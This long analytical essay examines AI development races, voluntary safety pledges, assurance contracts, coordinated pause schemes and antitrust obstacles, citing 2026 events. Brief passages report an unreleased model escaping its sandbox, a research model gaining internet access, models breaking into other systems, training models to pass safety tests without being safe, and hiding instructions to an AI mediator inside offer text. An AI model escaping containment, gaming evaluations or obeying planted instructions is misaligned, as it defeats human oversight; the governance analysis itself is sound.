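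A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. Suppose a developer loses *r* if it breaks a public pledge, because staff leave, customers switch or nobody believes its next promise. Like the fine in the first game, this loss deters racing if *r* is above 1. But a developer that binds itself alone is worse off than if it had never pledged, because its rival still races. Developers in this position will prefer a pledge too weak to stop them from racing, or one that lapses if rivals don't match it.

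Staff may be the most important source of *r*, since they are scarce, can move to a rival and see what happens inside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its framework for catastrophic risks, gives them some means of enforcement. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop them raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees have access to its full risk reports, although until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance did.

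Customers sometimes reward a principled stand. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused demands from the Pentagon, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which relayed an Axios report. But that dispute was front-page news, and few customers will notice a change to a security standard. The financial reward for winning the race against rivals is also very large. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

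### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can raise safety standards, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". A company adopts a responsible practice, and good candidates join because of it. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

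The spread of safety frameworks fits this account. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) that two of its internal safety reports parallel Anthropic's. But governments were also pressing for frameworks in those years, so recruitment can't fully explain the spread. Amodei's evidence is personal experience, and he doesn't count the practices that failed to spread.

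The mechanism should work best for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can copy easily. A long pause is easy to see, but a rival that benefits from it has little reason to copy it. Amodei also concedes that the leading company has the most influence over others, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In the same essay, he calls for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, which suggests he doesn't expect market pressure to be enough.

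### A model of pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can choose whether to pledge to develop safely, and others can punish those who break that pledge. In the main example, two developers compete for a prize of 10,000. Safe development costs 1 per round and takes 100 rounds. Unsafe development costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast, but it may end in a disaster that wipes out everything the unsafe developer has earned. Both developers also earn a little from products during the race.

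With a 50% risk of disaster, their formulas give these average payoffs per round:

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 51, 51 | 0.6, 76.2 |
| **A is unsafe** | 76.2, 0.6 | 38.5, 38.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but private and joint interests can align at other levels of risk. If the risk is 10%, two unsafe developers get 69.3 each, so both are better off taking the risk. Developers choose unsafe development when the risk is below about one third and safe development when it is above about 78%, and in both cases their choice is best for the pair. A rule is needed only between these levels, where unsafe development spreads although both developers would do better if both were safe.

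Punishing every unsafe developer helps when the risk is in the middle range but does harm when the risk is lower. If punishment takes few resources and is effective, it suppresses risk-taking that would have left both developers better off. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only when the risk is above one third, but it would have to know the risk. People often learn the risk of a new technology only after many are using it, when it is harder to control.

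Han and colleagues therefore let each developer offer a pledge of safety before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both offer it, and only a developer that breaks it can be punished. The developers can follow one of five strategies:

- Pledge, keep the pledge and punish a rival that breaks it.
- Pledge and keep it, but never punish.
- Pledge and break it.
- Refuse to pledge and develop unsafely.
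- Refuse to pledge but develop safely anyway.

The first two strategies switch to unsafe development if the rival won't pledge. This makes refusal unattractive when the risk is 50%, because a developer that refuses faces an unsafe rival and gets a payoff of 38.5, while two developers that keep their pledges get 51 each.

Breaking the pledge would bring a payoff of 76.2 if nobody responded. In the version with effective punishment, punishing cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the cheat falls behind. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, the punisher stops completely and some cheats survive.

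The researchers then simulated a population in which developers tend to copy successful strategies. Developers that openly refused to pledge took over when the risk was low, and nobody punished them. Developers that pledged and punished took over in the lower part of the middle range of risk, and safe development prevailed at higher risks. The results were similar when an outside institution punished developers instead. The pledge thus separates developers that take risks openly from those that cheat, without the regulator needing to know the level of risk.

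This case for leaving refusers alone assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. A catastrophe from advanced AI would have a large externality, meaning harm to others, so a developer that honestly refused to pledge would still endanger everyone else. Suppose that, in the 10% example, each developer's disaster also reduced its rival's payoff by 183 per round, less than four times what a safe developer earns. Developers would then gain nothing from both taking risks, even before counting harm to the public.

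The players in this model also can't withdraw a pledge once the race is under way. AI companies can, and have.

### From OpenAI's charter to the Seoul commitments

OpenAI made one of the earliest and most far-reaching pledges in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, the company wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

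OpenAI's charter commitment to stop competing with a value-aligned rival that is close to building AGI addresses the most dangerous part of the race, because a leader whose nearest rival stops competing has less reason to cut corners near the end. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to AGI, the details depend on a later agreement, and the charter sets no penalty for breaking the commitment. OpenAI has continued to compete with rivals that publish their own safety policies.

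In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, including testing models before release and protecting their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Improve the News' *Leading tech firms agree to White House AI safeguards* noted that the agreements didn't specify who would hold the companies accountable. Over the following year, nine more companies signed on.

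*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 signatories against a detailed rubric, using what each company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also score zero. Non-disclosure is still a serious failing for a pledge that relies on reputation, because outsiders need to know about a breach to punish it.

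At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds, so a strict company constrained itself more than a lax one.

Some voluntary commitments have since become law. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But Anthropic and OpenAI both address legal requirements in documents separate from their voluntary frameworks. OpenAI says its legal document applies the relevant parts of its voluntary framework, which also covers practices beyond the law. Any promise that goes beyond the legal minimum still depends on the company's willingness to keep it.

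In August 2026, leading AI companies accepted a voluntary arrangement that lets the American government review frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the text. That made the agreement even harder for outsiders to enforce, because staff and customers can't hold a company to terms they haven't read.

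### How the companies rewrote their pause pledges

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to stop development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It loosened some details in 2025. In May, eight days before it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from that standard. It argued that the relevant threats did not depend on a few employees stealing a model.

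Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) made the larger change, separating what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer pauses while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told Time, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

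What remains of Anthropic's pause pledge depends on its competitors. The pledge applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
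| All competitors near the frontier can make strong safety arguments | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close and careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is the situation the race models describe. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promises don't cover, but a rival can't rely on that. The first promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is closer to what is needed in the assurance game, but its condition is hard to meet. If Anthropic were 90% sure that each of four rivals met the condition, and its doubts about them were independent, it would be only 66% sure that all four did.

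Anthropic also decides when a model counts as highly capable. It revised that threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI was greatly speeding that progress up. It reasonably explained that the start of runaway self-improvement has proved difficult to define. But a company that can change the threshold as its models approach it can also keep them from meeting it.

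Defenders deny that Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary published alongside the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that an earlier description of such policies had promised delay "if needed", and that it would be odd to read this as an exception for cases where rivals weren't delaying too.

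Both may be right, which shows how little the pledge could do as a commitment device. In Han and colleagues' model, a developer that pledges and then races is a cheat. A company that revises its pledge before racing would instead count as an honest refuser and escape punishment.

OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protections, OpenAI wrote, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, shortened the exception to "we may adjust our requirements", a line that drew criticism in Fortune (2025).

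These conditions make the exception narrower than Anthropic's, but they still let other developers lower their standards to just above those of the least careful one. Each company that relaxes its rules may also add little risk compared with what its rivals have already added, even if the companies together add a great deal.

OpenAI retained a pledge to "halt further development" of the most dangerous models, those at its "Critical" level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. That level covers fully automated AI research and the most serious cyberattack abilities. In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

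Anthropic replaced its hard pledge with a list of public goals against which it grades itself. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met at least one of them in October 2026, almost three months early. That goal required an automated system to find ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. Reputation may well be enough to enforce goals like this, since a company can reach them without giving up its position in the race.

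### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies should have four layers of control:

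1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that problems are fixed.

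Under the Accord, the companies should also ensure that their models don't break into other systems, a response to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalties. It leaves open later legislation.

The Accord provides monitoring without enforcement. Monitoring alone could be enough in an assurance game if rivals saw the results, but the reports go to each company's own board. None of the four layers sets a capability level at which a company must slow down, so a company could comply fully and still race as long as its auditors found the controls working.

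Supporters saw the Accord as evidence that the industry could govern itself. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Huang argued that safety is how a company earns trust. Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. These arguments rest on reputation, which gives a company more reason to look safe to customers and voters than to accept a delay that customers would never notice.

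Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start". Basu summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Earlier in the year, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, had criticized voluntary commitments more broadly, telling Axios that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their pledges into law.

### OpenAI's pauses

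When Brockman signed the Accord, OpenAI was in the middle of its second pause in two months, a pause the Accord did not require. On August 7, OpenAI had said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and had slowed work on it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On August 18, OpenAI cited this evidence and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

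*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Axios described a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), new monitoring also added a computing overhead of about 20%. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power to get ahead.

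OpenAI may have slowed down partly because of its promise to halt at the Critical level, since it did so before it was certain that Astra had reached that level. But OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that contained the promise. A threshold in a voluntary policy can prompt a company to stop and think without determining what it does next.

The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, it has since run frontier training without live internet access. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI kept selling its products, and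 presented a range of new ones on the day of the Accord.

The pauses required a greater sacrifice than the Accord, so they give rivals better evidence of what OpenAI is willing to do. They are weaker evidence of whether it would hold back for the sake of others, because a company whose own models are escaping from their test environments has good private reasons to stop, including its security and legal exposure. Each pause also followed an incident and ended when OpenAI chose, so no rival could have planned its own restraint around it.

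Anthropic, too, has since done more than it had promised. On November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Holding back a release gives the public some protection from misuse, but the company can still use the model internally to build the next one.

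OpenAI now says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it wants rivals to face the same rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's proposed series of capability thresholds. At each one, every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The company has not yet specified where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

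## Pause agreements that take effect only if others join

The companies' pledges to pause have so many exceptions because a developer that stops alone falls behind rivals that continue. An assurance contract is a pledge that binds its signers only if enough others sign, so signers give up nothing if too few join. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they charge backers only once pledges reach a target.

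### Signing when the rival might not

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the idea with a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident who builds alongside everyone else gets 900, one who stays at home while the others build gets 950, and one who works on a dike that never gets high enough loses 100. Some residents stay at home because they fear wasting their effort, and others because they hope to benefit from their neighbours' work. The mayor can remove the fear of wasted effort by promising to start only if enough people turn up. If the mayor starts only when everyone agrees, nobody gains by staying at home either, because a single refusal stops the dike from being built and the town floods.

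The same pledge works in the first game between developers A and B, where each gets 3 if both take care and 1 if both race, and a developer that races against a careful rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 0. Suppose they can sign a pledge to take care that binds only if both sign. If either refuses, both remain free to race, and will. They now choose between signing and refusing:

| | B signs | B refuses |
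|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A refuses** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 1 either way. Signing is therefore at least as good for A as refusing, and the same is true for B. Neither can end up with the 0 that comes from taking care alone.

Both refusing is still an equilibrium, because neither gains by being the only one to sign. Any drawback to signing, such as legal fees or angry investors, leaves a lone signer worse off than if it had refused. If the drawback lowers its payoff by 0.05, it gets 0.95 instead of 1. But A should still sign unless it is almost certain that B won't. A's expected gain from signing is 2*q* − 0.05, where *q* is the probability that B signs. This is positive when *q* is above 2.5%, whereas in the assurance game A needed to be more than two thirds sure of B before taking care.

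Tabarrok's improvement, the dominant assurance contract, pays those who sign if too few others join. Suppose signing costs 0.05 and a sponsor promises 0.1 to a developer that signs alone. If B refuses, A gets 1.05 by signing and 1 by refusing. If B signs, A still gets about 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. Signing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both sign and the sponsor pays nothing.

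Tabarrok's later essay *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) gives an example. A public good costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. Each is asked to agree to pay $80 if all ten agree, and those who agree get a $5 bonus if the plan fails. Agreeing gains a person $5 if the plan fails and $20 if it succeeds, so people will agree whichever outcome they expect. The essay cites a 2017 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which contracts of this kind increased the provision of public goods.

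The bonus doesn't help if one developer prefers the race. Suppose again that A has a lead and expects 3.5 from an open race, while B expects 0.5. A will refuse a pledge worth only 3 to it, and B will sign to collect the 0.1 bonus, so the sponsor pays B and nobody pauses. A small bonus removes the risk of signing an agreement that both sides want, but it doesn't compensate a leader for giving up its lead.

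### What the pledge assumes

These results assume that developers keep the pledge once it takes effect. After both have signed, each can still get 4 instead of 3 by racing in secret. The pledge therefore needs inspectors and a penalty, like the fine in the first game.

The contract also needs a clear trigger, an observable event that puts a commitment into force or ends it. Signatures are easy to count, but a pause may also depend on a model reaching some level of danger, and on somebody deciding later that work can safely resume. If A believes the pause has ended and B doesn't, A's return to work will look like cheating to B.

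The list of players also has to be complete. If a third developer, C, races while A and B pause, A and B may both end up with 0, which is worse than an open race. Adding C to the contract solves this but gives C a veto. If seven developers each had an independent 90% chance of signing, the chance of all seven signing would be only 48%.

A lower threshold would make the contract easier to trigger, but it invites free riding. Tabarrok shows that if a contract is worth joining but needs only some of the players, exactly that many will sign and the rest will benefit without contributing. This does little harm to the others when the benefit is a dike, but a developer that keeps working while its rivals pause may overtake them.

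Choosing the terms is harder still when the sponsor doesn't know how much each player values the outcome. In one of Tabarrok's examples, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the good costs nothing to produce. With a large group, a profit-seeking sponsor sets the threshold at about half the members, and the contract succeeds only about half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* expresses doubt for a similar reason that such contracts can raise much money, because it is hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum. There are few frontier developers to identify, but how much each would value a pause is private information.

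### Pausing when a model fails a test

The most detailed plan for a joint pause came from two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
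3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, with outside help if necessary.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that started the pause.

They described four versions, which differ in what holds the developers to the scheme:

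| Version | What commits developers | Who monitors them | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Pausing requirements | The law | A regulator | The regulator |

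Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor was the best compromise between what would help society and what developers might accept, though they wanted legal requirements eventually. They expected developers to give an auditor this much power only if their main competitors did the same. A signature threshold would give developers that assurance, so the scheme could have one trigger for joining and another for pausing.

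A joint pause also gives developers a better reason to report a dangerous model, because the developer that reports it won't fall behind its rivals, as it would if it had to stop alone. Developers would also have a reason to share safety methods, since a rival's failed test would stop their own work.

The same rule lets a developer use a failed test against its competitors. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors, and that a developer that has fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. They suggest transparent tests and whistleblower protection, which would make it harder to fake a failure but wouldn't stop a developer from choosing when to report a real one. An auditor that tests every developer's models on a fixed schedule would give developers less control over the timing.

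Several of the obstacles they name concern whether the tests measure the right thing. A developer could train a model to pass the tests without making it safe. The model an auditor examines may also differ from the one the public gets, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Auditors could check for this by comparing digital fingerprints of the two models' weights. The pair left open how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause and how similar another model must be for its developer to have to pause too.

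Enforcement is also difficult, because a court will often make a company pay damages rather than force it to keep its promise. A company could pay the penalty and continue development, unless the contract tied the penalty to revenue and made it very large. Alaga and Schuett also raise the possibility of cloud providers cutting off a developer's computing power during a pause.

A pause could even end with a sudden jump in capabilities. Developers might keep improving their algorithms on small models, then apply those improvements when large training runs resumed. Safety research can have the same effect, since some methods that make a model safer also make it more capable. Alaga and Schuett would therefore limit computing power for safety work and cap capability gains during the pause.

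Their answer to worries about China has become less convincing. In 2023 they expected Chinese companies to have little incentive to build frontier models, partly because the companies feared the Communist Party's reaction. By 2026, a proposal for a pledge among frontier researchers listed Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies whose staff would need to sign.

### What the 2026 attempts created

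*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May, applied the assurance contract to employees instead of companies. Each signer would promise to stop, for at least *K* months, work on making AI more capable if at least *N* employees of every frontier company signed. The post did not set values for *N* and *K*. Signers could take leave, walk out or insist on doing only safety research. The idea came partly from biologists who had voluntarily halted research on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

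A website would check that signers worked at one of the seven companies. Until the pledge took effect, it would keep their names secret and publish the number of signers at each company without naming the company. Secrecy matters because a researcher who signed a failed pledge under their own name might lose their job. Staff on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The author saw no way to verify a work email address without some risk of the employer finding out.

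Signers could see from the public tallies when a walkout was close and prepare for it, but the tallies would also make bluffing easier. The proposal was meant to let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, so a researcher could sign to make the numbers look impressive and withdraw as the count approached *N*. Closing withdrawals shortly before the trigger would help, but the proposal has no penalty for people who sign and then keep working.

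One commenter doubted that a walkout would slow AI much if progress depended more on computing power than on researchers. The author replied that companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that researchers might be running out of time to have a major impact. As AI takes over more of the research, companies lose less when researchers strike. The author couldn't organise the pledge and offered it to anyone who might be able to, so the post created no obligation. It also didn't create common knowledge of researchers' willingness to stop, because nobody had yet counted how many were willing.

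Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In an assurance game, where expectations can decide the outcome, common knowledge can matter as much as a promise. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition for an international framework, was a step towards it. The 1,171 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

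The petition's signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. They didn't promise to do anything themselves, even if others did. Schulman wanted companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved. The petition made it widely known that many people inside the companies wanted the option to slow down, but it wasn't evidence that their employers would use that option.

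*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development at 10 a.m. on September 12. An hour later Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and at 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace frontier development. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction but said the details needed work.

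This was better evidence for a conditional agreement than the petition was, because the people who run the companies said it publicly and could see that their rivals had too. But their statements weren't binding, and none of them offered to slow by a stated amount if the others signed the same terms. The clearest commitment that day concerned monitoring. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic unilaterally to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside every company could eventually provide the verification that a joint pause needs.

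David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose their proposal as a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies. This is a poor test of their sincerity, because a company in an assurance game would refuse to slow down alone even if it sincerely wanted a joint slowdown. A fairer test would be to offer the companies a pledge that binds them only if they all sign, and see which ones refuse.

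### A mediator for secret offers

Companies may be reluctant to make such offers openly, because saying they would accept a pause reveals something about their position even if their rivals refuse. One proposed solution is a trusted mediator that collects secret conditional offers and reveals them only if they match. Developer A might offer to pause for six months if B and C do so too and admit inspectors. If the three offers are compatible, the mediator announces the terms. Otherwise, it deletes the offers, and A doesn't learn which rival was unwilling.

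A language model could serve as the mediator, reading offers in ordinary prose and suggesting compromises. It would run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip that hides data even from the machine's owner and lets outsiders check which program is running.

Whether developers have a reason to lie to the mediator depends on how it sets the length of the pause. Suppose each developer names its favourite length for a joint pause, and the mediator announces the shortest. If A wants six months and B wants three, the pause lasts three. A can't lengthen it by naming a higher number, and B could but doesn't want a longer pause. If each developer likes a pause less the further it is from its favourite length, both do best by being honest, and neither does worse than with no pause. The drawback is that this rule doesn't let A pay B for a fourth month, which A might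 gladly have done.

Payments bring back the incentive to lie. In the race where A has a lead, A needs at least 0.5 to accept joint care, and B would pay up to 2.5 for it. A mediator that splits the difference sets the price at 1.5. If A claims to need 1.5, the price rises to 2. If A claims to need 2.6, the deal fails although both sides wanted one. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to AI mediators too, and letting each side explain its needs to a model gives both more chances to exaggerate.

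A developer could also make an offer it didn't mean, to find out what its rivals would accept. The mediator could discourage this by making every match immediately binding and limiting how often each party may submit offers. Secrecy is weaker with two parties than with several, because if A makes a generous offer and hears that there is no match, it knows that B refused.

The parties might not trust the mediator. A state might be able to break into the chip. If the model were Claude, OpenAI might suspect Anthropic of shaping its judgement, and Anthropic would have the same worry about an OpenAI model. A party could also hide instructions to the model in the text of its offer. A short program that picks the shortest pause would avoid most of these problems, because every party could read it, but it couldn't find compromises. The mediator did well in Cobben and colleagues' scenarios, but the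 models in those scenarios had little reason to doubt it.

Even a mediator that everyone trusts can't tell whether the parties keep their word, and it may not protect them from being accused of making an illegal agreement.

### Whether rivals may lawfully agree to pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harms. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, which means they condemn them without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could put a joint pause in this category, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

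The features that would make a pause work also increase the antitrust risk. A firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties all help to prove that an agreement exists. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied antitrust law to Alaga and Schuett's four versions of a pause. Truly voluntary pausing raises little concern because there is no agreement. A contract among developers carries considerable risk. Separate contracts between each developer and a mutual auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

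Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses. European law makes anticompetitive agreements void, and a company can't rely on a penalty clause to hold its rivals to a pause if the whole contract is void.

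Six days after the September endorsements, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs seek to represent paying subscribers across the country. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, and they cite the July petition as evidence that the coordination began earlier (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

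The plaintiffs will need more evidence than similar statements, because courts have held that rivals who merely follow each other's lead have not made an agreement. The case still shows why companies may avoid signing a conditional pledge. Public statements that help rivals trust one another can later serve as evidence of a conspiracy, and a signed pledge would be much stronger evidence.

### Exemptions and their critics

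In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman saw no need to wait for a waiver before starting work on safety. Both may be right, since a company can admit evaluators on its own authority but can't arrange a joint pause that way.

Felstead discusses several remedies, some of them also in Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*:

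| Remedy | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which now excludes limits on output | Let courts judge safety pauses under the rule of reason | Companies could still lose in court |
| Pass an exemption modelled on a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information | Let developers warn each other of dangerous models | It might not cover the pause itself |
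| Issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors | Tell companies how federal agencies would judge a pause | Private plaintiffs could still sue |
| Ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan | Give companies its view before they act | It takes more work, and private plaintiffs could still sue |
| Require a pause by law at set capability thresholds | Largely remove the antitrust problem | Congress would have to agree |

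The amendment would cover only pauses that address a specific risk, have a time limit and allow for review. New guidelines may be the easiest to obtain. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust enforcement, withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, opposed the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether to write new ones, and a submission from the Mercatus Center called the inquiry "timely and welcome".

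But Ferguson is wary of the AI companies' request. Speaking in a personal capacity, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption at the same time, since new rules could protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which goes well beyond the waiver in Amodei's essay. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

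It is reasonable to suspect collusion, because a pause could raise profits as well as safety. Companies could sell their existing models for longer and spend less on training new ones, and a regulator can't observe whether profit or safety is the real motive. But the regulator can grant an antitrust exemption on terms that a cartel would dislike. A cartel would want to choose when the pause began and ended, so the exemption could leave both decisions to an outside auditor or agency. It could also forbid discussion of prices and expire unless the agency renewed it. Such terms would make collusion less rewarding without preventing a genuine safety pause, although any pause would still favour whoever was ahead when it began.

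## Waiting periods and compute caps on AI that builds AI

A law that slows every frontier developer in a country at once would largely avoid the antitrust problem, and it wouldn't have to stop development. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 target the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, in which each new model helps build the next. A waiting period, also called a deployment lag, delays when a new model may start doing research. A compute cap limits the share of a developer's computing power that may go to research, whichever model is doing it. The developer can keep selling its models under either rule.

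### Amodei's speed limit and Anthropic's trial

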